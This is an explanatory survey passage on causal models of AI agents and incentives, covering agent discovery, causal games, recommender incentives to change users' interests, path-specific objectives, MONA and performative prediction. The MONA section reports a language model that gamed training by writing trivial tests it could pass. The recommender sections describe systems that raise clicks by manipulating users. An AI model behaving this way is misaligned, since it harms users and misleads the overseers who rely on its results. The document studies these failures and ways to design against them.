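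The method also takes many experiments. If each of the six variables in the mouse example had only two possible values, there would be 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs and 2⁴ = 16 settings of the remaining variables, for a total of 480 comparisons. Ten variables would require 23,040 comparisons, and twenty would require about 100 million. These are upper limits, because the experimenter can move on to the next pair after finding one difference. Many comparisons share an experiment, so 192 different experiments are enough for the mouse example. But in 32 of them the mouse has to learn a new rule from scratch, and for an AI system that could mean 32 training runs. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist but usually require more assumptions.

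Two more tests determine which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They apply to each arrow M_W → M_V between mechanisms:

- Does the rule for V still respond to M_W when W no longer affects anything else?
- Does it stop responding when V no longer affects anything?

If both answers are yes, V is a decision and W is a utility. The arrow from M_U to M_D passes both tests, because the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake. The arrow from M_X to M_D fails the first test, because if a coin toss decided whether the mouse got any cheese, regardless of where the mouse went, it would have no reason to care about the ice.

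Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can give each variable any rule. Another assumption excludes agents that share a utility. If a robot is helping a human and both have the same goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

### How time disappears

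The mouse has to try repeatedly to learn that someone has moved the cheese, but its graph contains no repetition. Kenton and colleagues show how to get from repeated trials to such a graph, using the example of a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses one of several options, X, and receives a reward, U.

1. Unroll two rounds, with a mechanism for each variable. The choice and reward in round 1 both have arrows to the rule for choosing in round 2.
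2. Remove the choice and reward of round 1. The path from round 1's reward mechanism through its reward to round 2's rule becomes a direct arrow.
3. Merge the two copies of each mechanism.

The resulting graph has the edges X → U, M_X → X, M_U → U and M_U → M_X. It has the same form as the mouse's graph, and its variables are not dated.

The merged variables are unusual in that observing M_X means observing the rule in round 2, while intervening on M_U means changing how rewards work in both rounds. If someone changed the rewards only in round 2, the rule for that round wouldn't change, because the bandit learned it in round 1. The arrow M_U → M_X is therefore correct only for interventions that last across both rounds.

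The graph also assumes that learning has converged. After a single round, the bandit's rule depends mostly on luck. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring a mechanism by watching many rounds after the learner has settled, and they note that a perfectly precise measurement would take infinitely many. An intervention on an event, by contrast, changes a single round, after learning has finished. This difference between mechanisms and events resembles the earlier distinction between press and pulse interventions.

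Round 1's rule also affects round 2's rule, through the choice in round 1. Merging the two rules would turn this path into an arrow from M_X to itself, which Kenton and colleagues don't permit. Leaving the arrow out does no harm if the learner eventually forgets its first rule. This seems to be another requirement for merging, and some learners don't meet it. For example, a bandit that always picks the option with the best average reward so far, counts untried options as zero and never explores will stick with its first option forever once that option has given any reward, even if another gives rewards more often. Its final rule then depends on where it started, as the resting point of the earlier enzyme reaction did.

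### Two rules that depend on each other

Cycles appear when two agents respond to each other's rules. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) studies this with causal games, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents. Its main example is a job market based on a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence.

A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm then sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy, and decides whether to offer a job. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

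The events are acyclic, since the worker acts first and the firm second. But the worker's best rule depends on how the firm treats graduates, and the firm's best rule depends on who goes to university. The graph therefore contains the cycle M_W ⇄ M_F, where M_W is the worker's rule and M_F is the firm's.

Hammond and colleagues describe each agent's choice of rule with a rationality relation, which lists the rules the agent might adopt given all the other mechanisms. It's a relation rather than a function because several rules can be equally good. The usual relation is best response, which permits any rule that maximises the agent's expected utility. A set of rules that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome and corresponds to a solution of a cyclic SCM. When each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent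 can gain by changing only its own rule.

The job market has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Worker goes to university | Firm hires graduates | Firm hires non-graduates | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | with any probability | always | 5 |
| half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | always | 80% of the time | 4 |
| always | always | at most 60% of the time | 3.5 |

In the second kind, a hard worker expects a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one, so tossing a coin to decide whether to get a degree is as good as any other strategy. A third of non-graduates are hard-working, so the firm expects to lose 1/3 whether or not it hires a non-graduate. It is therefore willing to hire 80% of them.

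The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium occurs. If the worker and the firm learned by repeated play, one could remove the cycle by unrolling the learning over time, but the outcome might then depend on how each started.

### Which rules matter to which agents

Not every mechanism is relevant to every rule. Once the worker knows the firm's rule, for example, it makes no difference what the firm wants. Hammond and colleagues prove a test for this under best response. First, remove all the arrows between mechanisms, which leaves an acyclic graph. A mechanism is then relevant to the rule for a decision D if d-separation fails to separate it from either

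- the agent's utilities that D affects, given D and what the agent observes, or
- what the agent observes.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, apply the test to the job market. The first condition makes the worker's rule relevant to the firm's through the path

M_W → degree ← temperament → firm's utility

The firm observes the degree, which is a collider, so the path is open. This means that what the firm can infer about a worker from a degree depends on which workers get one. If everyone had to go to university, and the firm knew this, it could infer nothing from a degree. This would remove the arrow from M_W to M_F, which would break the cycle.

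In a footnote, Mishra and colleagues cite Pearl and Dechter for the claim that d-separation remains valid in cyclic graphs. Neal's counterexample showed that this isn't true in general, and even the corrected theorem requires a unique solution, which the job market doesn't have. The error seems harmless here because the relevance test runs on the acyclic version of the graph.

### Games with no solution, or several

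In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Write A and B for their choices, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If both must use deterministic rules, the best responses are

A = B

B = 1 − A

These equations have no solution and have the same form as the contradictory pair in Neal's counterexample. In a coordination game, both players win if the coins match, so the best responses are A = B and B = A. Those equations have two solutions, one where both coins are heads and one where both are tails.

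Random rules change the picture. Let a and b be the probabilities that the players show heads. In matching pennies, the first player's best response is heads if b is above ½, tails if b is below ½, and any a at all if b is exactly ½. The second player's is the reverse. The only solution is a = b = ½, and it exists because a best response can be a relation. (The coordination game also gains a third solution at ½.)

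Kenton and colleagues turn best response into a function by assuming that each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules. In matching pennies, this removes the only solution unless both players rank a fair coin toss first. In the main text, they say that a model can have no solution, one or several, like the game it represents. In the mathematical appendix, however, they assume exactly one solution before and after every intervention. This excludes matching pennies with deterministic rules, the coordination game and the job market.

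The assumption matters less for leave-one-out discovery, because the experimenter fixes every rule but one, which leaves no loop to solve. In matching pennies, the experimenter would correctly find that each player's rule depends on the other's, even though the two equations have no joint solution. The procedure can't show how the players will behave when nobody fixes their rules.

Random rules don't guarantee a solution either. Hammond and colleagues show that a game can lack an equilibrium if agents randomise separately at each decision and some of them forget what they knew or did earlier. They give one answer for each equilibrium when a game has several, so one can ask whether something is true in all of them or only in some.

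Two papers deal with the problem differently. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) replaces the relations with functions, so that the mechanisms form an ordinary cyclic SCM without noise. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) adds an explicit rule for selecting an equilibrium, much as White and Chalak did for equally good predictors, and treats a change to this rule as an intervention. In the coordination game, for instance, a public announcement might move both players from heads to tails without changing what either of them wants.

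### Before or after the agents choose

The effect of an intervention in a game can depend on whether the agents know about it. Agents can adapt to a pre-policy intervention, because it happens before they choose their decision rules, but not to a post-policy intervention, which happens afterwards. In a mechanised graph, pre-policy interventions are on mechanisms and post-policy interventions are on events.

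Suppose someone sends every worker in the job market to university, which costs the average worker 1.5. If the firm doesn't know about this, it keeps its old rule. In the first kind of equilibrium, nobody was going to university, so the firm's rule for graduates could be anything. If it hires them with probability r, the average worker gets 5r − 1.5, which ranges from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range. If the firm does know, it reasons that half of all graduates are hard-working and hires them all, so the average worker gets 3.5.

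Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. If the firm knows about it, a degree is uninformative, the firm hires everyone and workers get 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25 on average. No equilibrium of the original game includes this lottery, so one can ask what happens if someone imposes it, but not what to expect after observing that workers already behave this way.

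Regulators are usually interested in pre-policy interventions, because companies know the rules when they decide how to act. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Their model has two firms, a switching cost of £38 and some customers who never switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers pay £244. After it, one firm charges £288 and the other £250, which leaves the average customer about £29 worse off.

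These last two prices don't seem to be an equilibrium. The more expensive firm's customers who are willing to switch would be indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper firm could raise its price to £288 without losing any customers. If they leave, the more expensive firm could keep them by cutting its price by £1. Similar reasoning appears to rule out every other pair of fixed prices, so this loop, like matching pennies, may have no solution with deterministic rules.

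Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to interventions that only some agents know about. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. The intervention lets both go free if both cooperate, but only Alice knows this. Cooperating is now as good for her as defecting if she expects Bob to cooperate. If she therefore picks at random while Bob still defects, the reward for cooperation raises their expected total sentence from 4 years to 4.5.

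### When events themselves form a cycle

Keeping events acyclic takes some care when one of them is a prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent sees two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000 and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the second. An accurate predictor has put the $1 million in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

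The agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing, so the prediction affects the decision. If the prediction must also match the decision, there is also an arrow from the decision to the prediction, which creates a cycle. The cycle has no solution for an agent who takes only the second box when it's empty and both boxes when it's full, because any prediction will be wrong.

MacDermott and colleagues remove the cycle by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing a full second box. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent sees this, takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do if the second box were full.

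### Thermostats, thermometers and their designers

Whether something counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition depends partly on how long one waits for it to adapt. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt and will keep making a cold room colder, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a trained AI system may keep following its old policy when the world changes, while the training process would have produced a new one. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy.

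The thermostat from the earlier section seems to adapt in one respect, because it runs a heater half as much if the heater is twice as powerful. But it fails the second test for a decision. If the heater had no effect on the room, an agent that cared about the temperature would have no reason to adjust it when the room's temperature changed. The thermostat would still turn the heater up whenever the room was cold.

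The labels also depend on which variables an analyst includes. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory uses it to make a thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
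| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These results are compatible because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the two models. It is the way the factory turns blueprints into thermometers when the model includes the blueprint, but if the blueprint is left out, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, and that includes the designer's choices. Two analysts who choose different variables can therefore both follow the procedure correctly and still disagree about what the agent is deciding or what it wants. The abstract of the later journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more careful on this point than the original, describing an algorithm for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

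## Does the choice of model change which incentives an agent appears to have?

The same recommender can appear to have an incentive to influence a user's opinions in one reasonable causal influence diagram but not in another.

### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. The agent keeps its actual decision, but one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If U(X_d) is the resulting utility, there is an incentive on X when

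E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal decision rule, given what the agent observes. This isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility variable. Without such a path, either the decision doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect utility, so giving X a different value in this way doesn't change utility. If there is a path, the incentive appears in a model where each variable on the path copies the one before it. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive in every model with that graph, while a path shows only that at least one model with that graph has it.

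The theorem covers acyclic diagrams with one decision, in which each variable has finitely many possible values and the noise terms are independent.

### One recommender, two diagrams

Suppose a service chooses between two posts for a user. The second gets fewer clicks today but changes the user's interests in a way that leads to more clicks tomorrow.

| Today's choice | Clicks today | User's interests tomorrow | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
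|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option one | 0.6 | unchanged | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Option two | 0.5 | changed | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Tomorrow's clicks depend only on whether the user's interests have changed.

In a one-day diagram, the utility is today's clicks. The choice of post has arrows to those clicks and to tomorrow's interests, but tomorrow's interests have no arrow to the utility. The criterion therefore rules out an incentive to change them, and the service's best choice is option one.

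In a two-day diagram, the utility also includes tomorrow's clicks, which creates a path from the choice through the user's interests to the utility. Option two is now better, with 1.4 clicks to 1.2. If the service chose option two but the user's interests stayed the same, it would get only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks, so 0.3 of the 1.4 clicks come from changing the user's interests.

The right diagram depends on how the service learns. If training adjusts today's choice only in response to today's clicks, the one-day diagram is correct. If training also adjusts that choice in response to tomorrow's clicks, the one-day diagram omits an incentive the service has.

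Everitt and colleagues point out that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Suppose training gives tomorrow's clicks a weight of 0.2. Option one then scores 0.72 and option two 0.68, so the service chooses option one and doesn't change the user's interests. It still has an incentive on those interests under the definition, because option one would score 0.78 if they changed. The service acts on this incentive only if the weight is above 1/3.

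*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) compares incentives with intent. On one definition, an agent intends to influence a variable if some worse decision would have been at least as good had that variable been guaranteed to turn out as it does under the agent's actual decision. When both days count equally, option one would score 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 if the user were going to change anyway, which beats option two's 1.4. The service therefore chooses option two in order to change the user. With a weight of 0.2, the service has the incentive but not the intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intentionally causing an outcome requires the same kind of path as an incentive, so a missing path rules out both.

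### More than one decision

A real service also chooses what to show tomorrow, and its incentives at one decision can depend on the rules it follows at others. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9, 9. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second is, so there is an incentive to control the second digit only when the first is 9.

One can therefore ask whether an incentive exists under every policy, under some policy, or only under optimal ones. Carey shows that the original criterion can rule out all of these versions. Applying it means treating every decision except one as an ordinary variable and looking for a path from the remaining decision. As before, finding a path doesn't confirm an incentive.

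*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a related idea called strategic reliance. Decision A relies on decision B if changing only B's rule can make an optimal rule for A suboptimal. In the lock example, the second digit relies on the first, because any second digit is optimal when the first is 8, but only 9 is optimal when the first is 9. A graphical test from earlier work on games finds which decisions may rely on which, which helps to solve for the optimal rules efficiently.

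These results make it possible to analyse long unrolled graphs, but the criterion becomes less informative as the graph grows. Over a year, nearly everything today's choice affects will also affect some later click.

### Loops and equilibria

Folding the unrolled graph into one with a cycle makes this problem worse. In the one-day diagram, today's interests affect today's clicks, and the choice of post affects tomorrow's interests. Merging the two copies of the user's interests creates a path from the choice through interests to clicks. The path criterion now indicates an incentive to change the user, even though tomorrow's clicks don't count. The folded graph is the same whether the service learns from one day's clicks or two.

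Within a loop, every variable leads to every other. If the decision is in the loop and any variable in the loop affects utility, every variable in the loop lies on a route from the decision to utility, though the route may pass through the decision twice. The criterion no longer separates the variables the agent has reason to influence from those it merely affects. This is an inference from the shape of the graph, since Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover cycles.

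The half of the theorem that lets a missing path rule out an incentive would probably extend to simple SCMs, because in these models one variable can affect another only along a directed path. But the model would have to stay simple under every decision rule the agent might adopt. The earlier linear recommender fails this condition if the service's coefficient can rise from 0.8 to 2, because the model then loses its solution.

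An equilibrium model can instead omit an incentive. In the bathtub, the size of the drain has no lasting effect on the outflow, so the equilibrium graph has no arrow between them. Suppose an agent controls the drain and earns a dollar for each unit of water that leaves. The graph is acyclic, so the theorem applies, and it correctly implies that the agent can't raise its long-run income per minute. But doubling the drain area lowers the water level from 0.4 to 0.1. If the tub has a floor area of 1, this releases an extra 0.3 units of water and earns the agent an extra 30 cents. An agent that cares about total income therefore has an incentive to increase the outflow, but the equilibrium graph doesn't show this incentive.

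An equilibrium model of the recommender would compare 0.9 clicks a day with 0.6, if the user stays changed. It would show the incentive but leave out the 0.1 clicks lost on the first day.

### A recommender that optimises a model of the user

Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to remove the incentive to change users. The service's designers could reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In the new diagram, posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the utility, so the criterion finds no incentive to change them.

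Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on how the designers obtained the predictions. Suppose the model in the two-day example learned from logs that record clicks on the day of each post and the day after, and it predicts the daily average. It predicts 0.6 for option one and 0.7 for option two, so the service chooses option two. If option two stopped changing users, its average in new logs would be (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, and a retrained service would switch to option one. The service's behaviour therefore depends on how its posts change users, even though the diagram has no path through the user's later opinions.

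A mechanised causal graph makes the dependence visible:

how users react to posts → how the model predicts clicks → the service's decision rule

Everitt and colleagues anticipated this danger and specify that the model must predict whether the original user would click, for example by estimating how many clicks each post would get if the service offered it individually. Such a model predicts 0.6 for option one and 0.5 for option two, which removes the problem. But the diagram is the same for both ways of training the model, so nobody can tell from the diagram alone whether the service is safe.

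Carey's version of the proposal makes the requirement explicit by defining utility as the number of clicks the user would have given after seeing posts that don't change anyone's opinions. But nobody can observe those clicks directly, so estimating them requires further assumptions about how opinions change.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no arrows point into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. They think this condition is often reasonable, because causal models commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. That seems optimistic for systems that learn from their users, since any part of the system trained on users' behaviour has a mechanism that depends on how users react. Testing the condition would require changing those reactions and retraining the parts that learn from them.

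### An actor and its critic

A common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, combines a critic that estimates the reward for each possible action with an actor that picks the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used this design in 2019 to question whether incentive diagrams are reliable.

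The actor chooses between the two posts, and its reward is the total number of clicks over two days. A well-trained critic estimates 1.2 clicks for the first post and 1.4 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If the second post stopped changing users, the critic would lower its estimate for that post to 1.1, and the actor would switch to the first. The system as a whole therefore pursues clicks by changing the user.

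Suppose an analyst draws a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is an ordinary variable. The critic's goal is to make its estimate match the reward. The only path from its decision to its utility runs through the estimate, so under the criterion, the critic has no incentive to influence the user or the reward.

Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure instead identifies both the actor and the critic as agents. The incentive is still missing, because the actor's utility is just the critic's estimate for the chosen action. Neither agent has a path through the user to its own utility, and a criterion for single agents can't capture what the two do together. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent does have the required path, from the action through the user to the reward.

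Applying their condition would have revealed the error in the diagram. The actor's rule responds to the critic's, so if the actor is an ordinary variable, its mechanism has an incoming arrow.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* points out that Kenton and colleagues never argued for the coarser diagram. It makes that argument by extending to games the idea of an exact transformation between a detailed model and a simple one. A group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does.

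Such predictions need care because the actor's and critic's rules depend on each other, and the loop can have several solutions. The critic is scored only on actions the actor takes. If the actor always chooses option one, the critic can correctly estimate 1.2 for it and wrongly estimate 1.0 for option two. Neither part can do better by changing only its own rule, so the pair stays with option one and never learns that changing the user would bring more clicks. If the actor sometimes tries both options, the critic has to estimate both correctly, and this solution disappears.

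### Incentives that run through another agent

In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, two agents affect each other's utility, but no path leads from one agent's decision to its own utility. For instance, suppose an advertiser decides each month whether to buy space from the recommendation service, before seeing that month's posts. The space costs what 1.3 clicks per user are worth to the advertiser, and the service earns a fixed fee if the advertiser buys.

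Today's post can't affect this month's fee, so there is no path from the service's decision to its utility, and the criterion finds no incentives for the service. But if the advertiser knows the service's rule, it buys when the rule is to show option two, because it expects 1.4 clicks, and doesn't buy when the rule is to show option one, because it expects 1.2. The service's rule therefore affects its income through the advertiser's rule, and a service that takes this into account would change its users.

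The case satisfies Kenton and colleagues' condition if the advertiser counts as an agent, because only decisions have mechanisms with incoming arrows. The condition is therefore not enough when there are several agents. Kenton and colleagues assume in their theory that agents don't use this kind of influence, and leave open which real agents would learn to use it.

Carey raises the same concern about rivals who observe and respond to an agent's policy. He adds that modelling other agents can also rule out incentives, because assuming they behave rationally limits how the environment can respond.

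### The models compared

For the two-day recommender, the models give the following answers.

| Model | Incentive to change the user? | When the answer is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| One-day diagram | No | Training also counts tomorrow's clicks |
| Two-day diagram | Possible | Training counts only today's clicks |
| Graph with a loop | Flagged, whatever the training counts | Training counts only today's clicks |
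| Equilibrium model | Yes, if the change lasts | Early gains or losses matter |
| Diagram with predicted clicks | No | The predictions include the effects of changing users |
| Mechanised graph with predicted clicks | Depends on how the designers trained the model | The graph leaves out an arrow between mechanisms |

### Removing the path

Despite these problems, the criterion can help designers decide what to change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a good reward and easy for an agent to do deliberate harm. They propose training the agent to ignore any benefit that comes through its effects on these parts.

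To do this, the designers calculate the utility of each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action. With option one as the default, the user's interests stay unchanged in the calculation. Option one scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and option two scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the service chooses option one. The modified diagram has no path from the decision to the user's interests, so the theorem rules out an incentive to change them.

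The designers can simulate a trusted default policy, estimate how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. Freezing it gives the same result as Everitt and colleagues' model of the user's original opinions. Whichever method they use, the value they fill in must not depend on the agent's action. In the two-day example, even a poor guess about tomorrow's interests would do no harm, because it adds the same number of clicks to both options. The logs caused trouble because their click counts for each post included the clicks it gained by changing the user.

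Ignoring a variable is different from protecting it. In another example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the shortest path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes a longer path and gets a reward of 1. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it has no goal of keeping the person out of the river.

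The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions with other purposes are unlikely to harm it. If option two got 0.7 clicks today instead of 0.5, it would score 1.3 against 1.2 even with tomorrow's interests held fixed, and the service would change the user as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary scoring with three versions of their objective in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and the better recommenders periodically replaced the worse ones. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

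For cases where any change to the user is undesirable, Carey suggests an impact measure, which penalises the agent when a variable moves away from a baseline. In the two-day example, a penalty of 0.3 for changing the user lowers option two's score to 1.1. The penalty adds a path from the decision through the user's interests to the utility, so the agent has an incentive to control those interests to keep them near the baseline. This incentive would be useful if other people were posting extremist material, but it would also give the service a reason to prevent changes users would welcome.

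### Shortening the horizon

Designers can also remove incentives by limiting which rewards count. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Their theorem uses the path criterion to conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent incentives over every later state and reward, while their method limits them to the current step, including the overseer's approval. The conclusion about ordinary training is slightly too strong to draw from the graph alone, which shows that those incentives are possible but not that they exist.

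In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and got a high reward, but it did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with the new method got a lower reward but did much better on the separate tests.

The method works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. In the two-day example, an overseer who disapproves of changing users might give option one an approval of 0.6 and option two an approval of 0, so the scores are 1.2 and 0.5. If the approval instead comes from a model trained on the next day's clicks, it is 0.6 for option one and 0.9 for option two. The scores are then 1.2 and 1.4 again, and the service goes back to changing users. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found in experiments that approval based on outcomes can bring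 back the behaviour they were trying to prevent. The cause resembles the problem with predicted clicks, since users' reactions affect the rule for giving approval.

### Carey's assessment

Carey thinks the causal approach has succeeded in organising AI safety research. Researchers had proposed separate remedies for agents that manipulate users, tamper with their own rewards or shift the data they learn from. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt showed that many of these remedies are versions of a path-specific objective.

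He is less positive about practical use and notes that few experiments have applied the theory. Analysts often don't know the causal structure well enough to draw the diagram. If they have plenty of experimental data, they may be able to measure an agent's effects directly, without the diagram. Nobody has established how often an incentive that the diagram permits arises.

Measuring the strength of an incentive is harder still. In the two-day example, the 0.3 clicks are the difference between the clicks after option two and the clicks there would be if the service showed option two but the user's interests developed as they would under option one. No experiment can put the same user in both situations, so estimating the difference requires further assumptions. Carey recommends that future work start from particular safety problems and use incentive diagrams only where they help, instead of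 developing new incentive concepts and then looking for applications.

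## What happens when a predictor influences what it predicts?

A published forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p of a petrol shortage each week, and some readers respond by filling their tanks early. The actual probability of a shortage is then

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the newspaper first publishes a forecast of p = 0, shortages occur in 20% of weeks. It retrains its forecasting model on these outcomes and publishes 0.2, which raises the probability of a shortage to 0.3. The next forecasts are 0.3 and 0.35, and later ones converge to 0.4. At this fixed point the forecast is accurate, because publishing 0.4 leads to a shortage in 40% of weeks.

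Now suppose the newspaper judges forecasts by their squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't. The expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

which is lowest at p = 0.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probability of a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains on past outcomes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Accounts for its influence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

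A forecaster that accounts for its influence therefore gets a better score by predicting no chance of a shortage, even though one still happens one week in five. The equations p = q and q = 0.2 + 0.5p form a cyclic SCM whose only solution is p = q = 0.4. This model describes where retraining ends up, but it does not show that a forecaster could gain by steering readers away from that point.

Here steering happens to prevent shortages. If the 0.2 in the formula were 0.3, the error would be 0.3 − 0.1p, and the forecaster would publish 1. Shortages would then occur in 80% of weeks, compared with 60% at the fixed point. The forecaster lowers its error by making the event more predictable, whether or not that helps anyone.

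### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of predictions that affect their targets. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data when a model with parameters θ is in use. They distinguish two kinds of model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged.
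- A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each alternative is judged on the data that the alternative would produce.

In the petrol example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal. When predictions have no influence, the two coincide.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two types of people, where each person's outcome depends partly on the prediction about them. With one choice of numbers, the stable model correctly predicts probabilities of 75% and 25% for the two types. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, and the actual probabilities move to 77% and 23%. It exaggerates the difference between the types, which makes the actual difference larger and the outcomes easier to predict.

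Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the effect of changing a model into learning and steering. Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.4 and considers switching to 0. If readers didn't react, the error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40, which is the learning part. Their reaction, the steering part, then lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.20. Data collected at a stable point reveal only the learning part, so they never show that another model would do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers.

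### When retraining settles

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts were bound to invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. For a single probability, this can be proved by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square. A continuous curve from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

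Retraining may still fail to find that point. If q = 1 − p, then 0.5 is a fixed point, but a newspaper that starts at 0.2 will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance by this ratio or less. For the petrol forecasts, ε is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so the distance halves each time. Removing any one of the conditions allows cases in which retraining never settles.

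Above this threshold, even finding a stable point can be computationally hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the general problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when the ratio is even slightly above 1.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence, but for the petrol forecasts their bound on the distance is 0.5, which is loose for numbers between 0 and 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error. The same happens to the newspaper if q = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining then leads to a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected error of 0.25, higher than that of any other forecast.

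### Learning how much a prediction matters

In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption excludes the earlier recommender whose users stay changed, unless the analyst waits for them to settle.

Anticipating the effect of a new model requires knowing how outcomes respond to predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies this with a graph in which a person's features affect both the prediction and the outcome, and the prediction also affects the outcome. For example, a lender's prediction that a borrower will default can raise the borrower's interest rate, making default more likely.

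Suppose a borrower's average loss is 0.3x + 0.5 × prediction, where x is a risk score. Retraining leads to the prediction 0.6x, and the average loss in the lender's records is then also 0.6x. These records are equally consistent with predictions having no effect, because everyone with the same x received the same prediction. If the lender switches to a model that predicts 0.2x, the average loss falls to 0.4x, but an analyst who ignored the influence of predictions would still expect 0.6x.

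Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which recorded data are enough to separate the two effects:

- The predictions contain some randomness.
- The predictions are discrete, so that people with almost identical features can receive different ones.
- The deployed model is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome is.

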